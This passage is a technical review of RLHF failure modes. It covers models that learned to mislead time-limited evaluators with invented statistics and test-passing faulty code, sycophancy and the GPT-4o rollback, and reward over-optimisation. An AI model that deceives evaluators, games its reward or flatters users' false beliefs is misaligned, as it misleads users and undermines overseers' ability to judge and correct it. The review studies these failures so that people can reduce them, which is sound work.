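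They trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its puzzle. They chose this rule because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

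Thirty-five hired readers and 10 students of computer science or electronics judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which came from which. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them, and the students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Both groups earned more when their judgments were correct.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
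|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the outputs became hardly any more correct. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than coin tosses, even though they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them. Training had made the models' errors harder to detect. Before RLHF, a model might start by defending answer A and finish by defending B. Afterwards, it argued consistently and supported its choice with invented statistics that readers found authoritative. Its faulty programs were more tangled and could pass every test the evaluators thought of.

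Wen and colleagues present all this as the result of standard practice. The programming reward clearly isn't standard, as it involves no learned reward model, although it agreed with the evaluators' judgements almost as well as they agreed with each other. The question-answering setup looks more ordinary. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found most fault with that part in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique presented at ICLR in 2026.

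They had wanted to build on the experiment, but while rerunning it they noticed that their trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They traced this to the code, which cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and judged that the cut version lacked the information needed to answer the question in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models scored arguments about the story without receiving any of it, so they could hardly reward correctness. The policy had little chance of being correct anyway, and its accuracy stayed close to the 50% that guessing would give.

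Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and let that model reason before answering. With the Chatbot Arena data, RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, reversing the original result. When they restored the truncation and kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So access to the story explains most of the gain in accuracy, but something about the newer model or the reasoning also matters. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. They also found cut-off prompts in roughly a third of the programming problems, and a limit on program length that may itself have encouraged dense code.

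The original researchers defended leaving out the story as realistic, because people who evaluate long documents often can't read all of them. That is true of some rating work, but with the story missing, the experiment shows only that a policy trained against a reward that can't detect correctness will learn to sound correct, and that people with three minutes to check will be fooled. It doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in deployed products trained on users' reactions. Their rerun suggests that the incentive matters less where a model can get more reward by being right. If so, misleading persuasion should be worst on tasks that are hard for the model to do and for people to check, which is where developers would most like to rely on human feedback.

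Hiring more raters under the same time limit wouldn't help much, because most of them would fall for the same argument. Spending the money on fewer, more careful judgements might help more.

### AI help for raters

The usual proposal for such tasks is to have an AI system help with the checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Human raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. An AI rater with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times and took a majority vote, using the size of the majority as its confidence.

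| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people replacing it where its confidence was 62% or lower | 89.3% |
| The same, with the people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The first row is a warning about human feedback on factual questions, and the third is a reasonable argument for RLAIF. But people were more accurate than the AI rater on the 280 sentences where it was unsure, getting 71.3% right compared with its 60.5%.

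The kind of help the AI gave raters mattered as much as whether it gave any. Raters who saw its verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much, including when it was wrong, and did worse than raters who saw only search results and quotations from them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the same concern that a rater given a persuasive explanation may always defer to it, which would leave little point in having the rater. As raters became more skilled with practice, the search evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that included more of the AI's opinion made them do worse.

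Earlier results that Jain and colleagues review are similarly mixed. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out errors in code, beat individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. Debate between AI systems has helped human judges only when the debaters knew something the judges didn't.

These experiments measure the quality of ratings. Jain and colleagues did not train a model on the improved ratings, so their experiment doesn't show how well the gains would last once training began to favor arguments that would mislead both the person and the assistant. They also relied on careful human raters to establish which sentences were accurate, so the method has only been tested where people can find the truth with enough effort. An AI rater that receives the same incomplete log as a person also lacks the missing information. In the CUDA example, it would need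 access to the computer.

### Raters who disagree for reasons nobody recorded

Even raters who see everything and judge it well may want different things, and RLHF normally pools their choices without recording who made them or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context, which includes a rater's income, mood and reading of the instructions. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

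*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. If everyone compares every pair, the votes are as follows. (The last column is the reward that the Bradley-Terry model then assigns, with blue set to zero.)

| | Votes against red | Votes against blue | Votes against green | Borda count | Fitted reward |
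|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0.31 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 | −1.24 |

Three out of five people rank blue first, and blue beats each of the other options by three votes to two. The reward model still ranks red first and predicts that 58% of people will choose red over blue, when only 40% do.

One number per colour can't reproduce all three results, so the fit has to compromise. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the fit preserves each option's total number of wins. For red, the model predicts 2.9 votes against blue and 4.1 against green, which add up to the correct 7. An option with a higher reward always has more predicted wins in total, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by total wins.

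Red wins here only because green is one of the options. Without green, blue would beat red. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses a version of the Borda count that weights each rival by how often it appears in the comparisons. With these weights, red comes first only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled options. In RLHF the options are mostly the language model's own responses, so the ranking of two good answers can depend on how often the model writes a particular bad one.

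The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from a fixed list of options, and a reward model that can give each option any score. Real training meets none of these conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that an election has a short list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an enormous range of related responses and itself changes as the data comes in. The Borda count is therefore a guide to what RLHF tends towards when raters disagree, but it won't predict every score.

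Hidden context also conceals how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students. Suppose, using invented benefits, that 80% of users lose 1 unit when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20% gain 10. Mentioning them brings an average gain of 1.2 but loses 80% of comparisons, because a slight preference and a strong one produce the same label. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. The usual reward model does get the ranking right if the unrecorded differences between raters affect every response in the same way, as random noise would.

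Inconsistent raters can, oddly, be more informative here than consistent ones. Someone who barely prefers one answer may choose the other on a different day, so a near-even split in that person's choices reveals a weak preference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* assumes raters of this sort and bounds how bad the Borda winner can be. If benefits run from 0 to 1 and $k$ measures how sharply choices follow them, the best option's average benefit is at most

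$$\left(\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}\right)^2$$

times the Borda winner's. That is about 1.2 for $k = 1$ and about 25 for $k = 10$, when raters almost always choose whatever is clearly better for them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model output a range of possible rewards for each response, with a wide range indicating that raters disagreed. They tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on both sets of choices scored the harmful response higher on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One version of their method, which scores each response near the bottom of its range, reduced this to 13.4%. It also lowered accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts from 68.2% to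 66.2%. They did not train a chatbot with any of these reward models.

Scoring near the bottom of the range is cautious, which suits jailbreaks because refusing is usually safe. But it gives heavy weight to whoever objects most, which would be a strange way to choose between writing styles. The theorem about average benefit also still applies, because the method learns from the same comparisons.

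Disagreement between raters may also not reflect real differences in preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some raters have no opinion and make one up on the spot. Such answers would do little harm if they were random, but in the two datasets the researchers examined, the inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A developer could detect this problem by asking each rater the same question twice, but about the same money would then buy a dataset half the size.

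RLAIF avoids most disagreement between raters by having one model apply one set of principles. Someone still has to choose the principles, but they can include things that comparisons can't. A developer could write that the admissions chatbot should mention financial aid even though most users don't need it. Jain and colleagues' results don't show whether an AI judge would apply such a principle well, because their raters were judging facts.

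## Sycophancy: how optimisation enlarges a bias in the ratings

A sycophantic model agrees with a user's stated or implied view when that view is false or unsound. Researchers can trace this fault from the ratings to the finished model more closely than most other faults, because they have studied what raters choose, what reward models learn from those choices, and how far optimisation then moves the policy.

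### Raters who prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta assistants they tested. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a famous poem, even when they could name the right poet if asked. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user questioned its answers.

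"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether the ratings encouraged sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described each pair of responses by 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, and a statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effects were small, with no single feature changing a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and the raters also favoured truthfulness.

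Another test used prompts about 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive endorsement of the misconception to a simple correction 95% of the time. This comparison favoured the endorsements, because the corrections gave no explanation and each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model usually preferred corrections that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

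Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling made responses less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes and gave biased feedback more often, though it was already sycophantic when that stage began. A theory of how optimisation affects sycophancy therefore has to explain decreases as well as increases.

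### From a small bias to a large one

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which the best policy reweights the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so their formulas look different.) Let $g(x,y)$ be any feature of a response. For sycophancy, $g$ is 1 if the response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. Its average under the best policy is

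$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[g\, e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z(x)}.$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model. Subtracting the reference model's own average of $g$ therefore leaves a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

So training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour correlates positively with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference model's responses. This holds for any reward.

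Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.2, every correction scores 0, and β is 0.1. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ is $e^2$, or about 7.39, for agreement and 1 for correction. $Z$ is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7, or 2.92, and the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 1), or 1.34. Dividing the covariance by $Z$ gives an increase of 0.46, so agreement rises from 30% to 76%.

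Under Bradley-Terry, a lead of 0.2 means that raters choose the agreeing answer only 55% of the time, about the size of the effects that Sharma and colleagues found. Someone reading the comparisons would see raters almost evenly split, yet a model trained on those comparisons would endorse the false belief three times out of four.

| $\beta$ | Factor by which agreement gains on correction | Agreement after training, from 30% | Agreement after training, from 2% |
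|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 34% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 39% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 76% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 96% | 53% |

The last column shows the benefit of starting with a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs. Strong enough optimisation still overcomes it.

When β is large compared with the differences in reward, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change in agreement is approximately

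$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big),$$

where $p$ is the reference model's rate of agreement and the two $\bar r$ terms are the mean rewards of agreeing and correcting answers. Under weak optimisation, then, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have the higher mean reward and falls if corrections do. For β = 1 in the example, the approximation gives a rise of 4.2 points and the exact formula gives 4.4.

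Average scores can mislead under strong optimisation, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few very high scores. Suppose that 1% of the corrections are excellent and score 1, while the other 99% still score 0. Agreeing answers still have a clearly higher average score, and at β = 1 agreement still rises to 34%. At β = 0.1 it falls to 1.4%, because the excellent corrections now dominate. A few flattering answers with very high scores could have the opposite effect. This may partly explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results, although nobody has checked.

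Best-of-N has a similar formula, with a response's rank in place of its exponentiated reward, so the size of a lead doesn't matter. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, even by 0.001, the best of four responses will agree with the user 76% of the time in this example, because it will be a correction only if all four are.

### Why agreeing answers score higher

The equation takes the reward as given. To explain why a reward would favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues consider comparisons in which a rater chooses between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. They average the log-odds that raters choose agreement over the pairs the reference model would produce. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, this average bias equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is still positive if the bias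 outweighs the misfit.

Agreement can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and that the other 10% are so absurd that they lose 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but its average log-odds is −0.09, so weak optimisation would make the model slightly less sycophantic. A developer who counted only wins would expect the model to become more sycophantic.

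Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. Based on the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

They tested how often real reward models give agreement the higher score. For each of several thousand prompts in which a user suggested an answer or challenged one, they generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the responses. Agreement had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and correction had it on the rest.

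Optimisation should make a model more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher. When the researchers applied best-of-N to a version of Llama 3, agreement rose with N on those prompts and fell on the rest. A published version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the SFT version.

The direction of these results is more reliable than the 30–40% figure. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so the reward models may have been reacting to an encouraging tone or to length. Some prompts also have nothing to correct, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and those built from a template in which the user suggests the correct answer. The researchers did not train their own policy, so they could not vary β and check the predicted amounts.

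### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract an amount λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is

$$\lambda(x) = \max\Big\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\Big\},$$

where each $m$ is the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers of that kind. In the example this is 0.1 × log 7.39, or 0.2, which exactly cancels the advantage. They prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the reference model, the one this penalty produces has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy. In that sense it gives up as little as possible of what RLHF taught.

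The guarantee is modest, because the model in the example goes back to endorsing the false belief 30% of the time. A developer would need a penalty of about 0.41 to reduce that to 5%. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is also impractical. A single penalty for all prompts is feasible, but it only holds agreement steady on average, so it will be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

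A more serious difficulty is that the penalty requires a detector to identify, during training, which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it. A response can endorse a belief by what it leaves out, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector will learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. A detector that could reliably identify false beliefs would be useful for much more than this penalty, since a developer could use it to reward correct answers directly.

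Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who had earlier reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. That result supports such penalties in general, but it doesn't show that the minimal one preserves more of a model's other qualities.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Users complained that the model praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

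OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and most signals from a small trial with users were positive. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

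OpenAI is a good source for what it changed and which tests it ran, but its account of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. It believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the problem. Neither post reports that OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs data, which would be the obvious way to test the effect of that data.

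The covariance result makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, because it shows how a small change in the reward could have a large effect. Suppose the older signals together score agreement 0.1 below correction, and the new signal adds 0.3 to agreement. With the same 30% starting rate and a β of 0.1, a model trained on the old reward would agree 14% of the time, and one trained on the new reward would agree 76% of the time. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published the real ones. Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt, the arrangement Shapira and colleagues expect to be worst. But one incident with several simultaneous changes can't confirm their conjecture.

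The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side comparisons. Any preference for agreement that had biased the reward would also have made the new model look better in the trial.

### Sycophancy in current models

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave difficult multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. These are not rates of sycophancy, because on half of the questions the model's first answer was wrong and the user's suggestion was right. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%, so Opus 5 is harder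 both to mislead and to correct.

In a separate test with only wrong suggestions, claims from an expert or a reference work swayed the models far more often than claims from the user, which swayed them more than a neutral third party's. The models deferred to the user about as much when they were told that only an independent grader would see the answer. This suggests that they give the user's claim too much weight as evidence, rather than adjusting the answer to please whoever will read it. RLHF could still be the cause, since training on human approval could have taught them to overvalue users' claims.

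Any remedy for sycophancy faces a trade-off between resisting bad suggestions and accepting good ones. Instructions telling the models not to be sycophantic also made them less willing to follow reliable sources. In two small open models, the researchers removed 1,000 weights selected using only examples of sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer valid corrections from experts and tools. Nobody has run the same test on a reward penalty. A penalty would probably have a similar effect if its detector often mistook true beliefs for false ones.

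None of this shows which stage of training causes sycophancy. Earlier studies had attributed it to pretraining, instruction tuning or preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 open models from five families, most of them at several stages of training. They concluded that the word "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins.

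Every base model tested already deferred to claims included in the question, and the base models gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. The tendency to give up a correct answer after the user objects mostly appeared in post-training. When the user wrote only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that could be measured usually kept their answers. The released models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones.

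This second behaviour was already present after SFT, before any preference training. In Tülu 3, the SFT model gave way most often and DPO reduced the problem, but in OLMo 2 the problem grew at every stage. This is consistent with the covariance result, under which preference training can either increase or reduce the behaviour, though Yao and colleagues did not measure the rewards implied by the two datasets. Their main experiments used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots.

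They also found that post-training made models much more confident in whichever answer they preferred. A confident model changes its answer less often even if it gives the user's claim just as much weight, so a low rate of changed answers can reflect overconfidence. Comparisons between studies are also risky because researchers measure sycophancy in different ways. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ones and pointed out that current research doesn't check whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

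### Whether more preference data would remove it

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), which contains no experiments, claims that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy. Cheng argues that an answer's quality depends on too many interacting considerations for comparisons to convey, while agreement with the user is a simple pattern that a reward model can easily learn instead. He would rather train models on what is wrong with a response, because he thinks errors are separate, checkable and finite.

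More comparisons from the same raters don't correct a bias that most of them share, so the claim is partly right. But the bias depends on who the raters are and which answers they judge, and different data can reverse it. The public reward models already favoured correction on most prompts. Sharma and colleagues made the Claude 2 reward model less sycophantic without new comparisons, by putting a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation it was scoring. The model had evidently learned something about truthfulness that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

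Cheng's evidence for his alternative is weaker than he suggests. He cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude, which he describes as trained primarily with Constitutional AI, is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences. Their paper doesn't support this, since it found sycophancy in both Claude models, and GPT-4 was the assistant least affected by users' suggested answers. Claude 2's reward model was also trained on human judgements of helpfulness. Another of his examples, a method that trains only on wrong answers, succeeded in mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

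Asking raters what is wrong with a response would not avoid the problem, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will mark the correction as an error. Raters who know the subject or have time to look things up would help under either method. A developer can also check for the bias before training the policy by collecting pairs of answers, one agreeing with a false belief and the other correcting it, and comparing the average reward for each kind. This check is most reliable when optimisation is weak, and it requires questions whose answers the developer already knows.

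## Over-optimising the reward model

Over-optimisation means optimising a reward model past the point where the quality it is meant to measure stops improving. Unlike sycophancy, which starts with the raters' own bias, it can happen even when the raters make no mistakes, because the reward model learns from a limited range of responses and the policy then moves outside that range.

Suppose the SFT model's answers to a question average 150 words, with a standard deviation of 30. Raters tend to prefer the longer of two answers because it contains more, and the reward model learns that 100 extra words are worth 1 point. If length follows a normal distribution, reweighting the answers by $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts the average by $0.01 \times 30^2/\beta$, or $9/\beta$ words. (All of these numbers are invented.)

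| $\beta$ | Average length after training | Share of the SFT model's answers at least that long |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 150 words | 50% |
| 1 | 159 words | 38% |
| 0.1 | 240 words | about 1 in 740 |
| 0.05 | 330 words | about 1 in a billion |

If people stop wanting longer answers at around 250 words, the comparisons will barely show it. The reward model could accurately predict raters' choices between the SFT model's answers and still be wrong about nearly everything the policy writes at β = 0.05. High accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise.

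### Length, formatting and the over-optimised summariser

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The models learned to write longer summaries within that limit. Controlling for length reduced how often people preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones by about 5 points, to around 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over one of the same size trained only by supervised learning. Most of the improvement was therefore real. Some of the extra length was probably useful, since a longer summary can cover more of the post, but a policy can also be rewarded for length without covering more.

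Strong optimisation can exploit formatting in the same way as it exploited agreement in the sycophancy example. If raters slightly favour answers with bullet points, all else equal, it will spread bullet points even to answers where they make no sense.

Stiennon and colleagues also trained summarisers against an early version of their reward model with a range of optimisation strengths. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With more optimisation the summaries got worse, although the reward model predicted they would keep improving. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

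### Where quality peaks

Tracing such a curve in detail takes more human ratings than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true quality of a response. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

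They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-N the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so nobody has to estimate it. The gold score fitted a different formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The initial policy scores zero. The positive numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. (The original paper uses α and β, but β here is the weight of the KL penalty.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

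With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the best-of-N curve peaks where $a - 2bd = 0$, at $d = a/2b = 2$, with a height of $a^2/4b = 1$. A distance of 2 is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to an N of about 147.

| N | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

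Choosing from 60,000 responses is hardly better here than choosing from four. The top of the curve is fairly flat, so a developer who misses the best N by a factor of ten in either direction loses little. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so developers can't use it to tell when they have passed the best N.

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$ and then falls more slowly than the best-of-N curve. It returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance, while the best-of-N curve does so at twice its own. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so a developer can learn little about a safe KL budget for one method from a safe budget for the other.

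Larger proxies made $b$ smaller, which delayed and softened the decline. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

The main weakness of this design is that the labels come from a gold model instead of a person. The experiment measures only the proxy's errors in imitating the gold model, so human raters' own mistakes would not show up in these curves.

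### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error alone would not produce a peak. Suppose that the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of a response then rises by

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

for every point of proxy score. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is real and the other half is luck. The policy disappoints the developer, but it never gets worse.

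Because their gold scores did fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that there was another cause. They attribute most of the fall to responses outside the proxy's training distribution, where a feature that used to indicate quality no longer does. Their example is also length, and they add that policies writing very long answers when people would have preferred short ones had been a problem in other experiments.

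One of the questions Gao and colleagues used was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Of 10 answers from the policy, a small proxy scored a sponge highest. With 100 answers, the top-scoring one was a tornado, described as swirling air full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, the proxy's top-scoring answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues point out that results for individual questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages. The pothole's score also shows that the gold model can itself score answers oddly.

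### When a KL penalty protects

Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty partly to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response. Its more familiar purpose, keeping the policy near text that the reward model can score, assumes that a policy close to the reference model can't do much damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.)

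They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

Under a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can behave almost exactly like the reference model and still earn as much reward as it likes. It does so by producing, very occasionally, a response with an absurdly high score. Suppose the policy gives responses scoring above $t$ with probability $10/t$, which adds at least about 10 to its average reward. The cost depends on how rare such responses were before training. The table compares a heavy tail, in which their original probability is $1/t^3$, with an exponential one, in which it is $e^{-t}$. (These distributions are chosen for illustration.)

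| Score $t$ | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn a high reward while keeping its KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily small, so increasing the penalty coefficient β doesn't help. If the very high scores are errors, the policy's responses are no better on average than the reference model's, however high its reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The exact solution of the RLHF objective is also undefined, because its normalising constant $Z(x)$ is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward.

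When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the result is as good as the other was bad. As β falls towards zero, the true value of the optimal policy's responses rises without limit, provided that the reference model can produce responses of unlimited value. Independence is essential. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that is right on average for responses of every quality but makes errors only on mediocre ones. If a developer keeps only responses above some very high score, almost all of them will be mediocre responses with lucky errors. (They prove this for a cut-off on the score, not for a KL penalty.)

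They then examined two open reward models. The scores looked roughly normally distributed on text from a language model, which suggests light tails, although the result on random strings of tokens was less clear for one of the models. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL divergence and raise average reward by only about 0.03. A better search might still find a sequence that raises reward more for the same divergence.

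If the errors are light-tailed, it is unclear why Gao and colleagues still found over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think errors depend on quality, so that the responses with the largest errors also tend to be bad. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Their result shows that a KL penalty can't guarantee safety, but it probably doesn't explain ordinary cases of over-optimisation.

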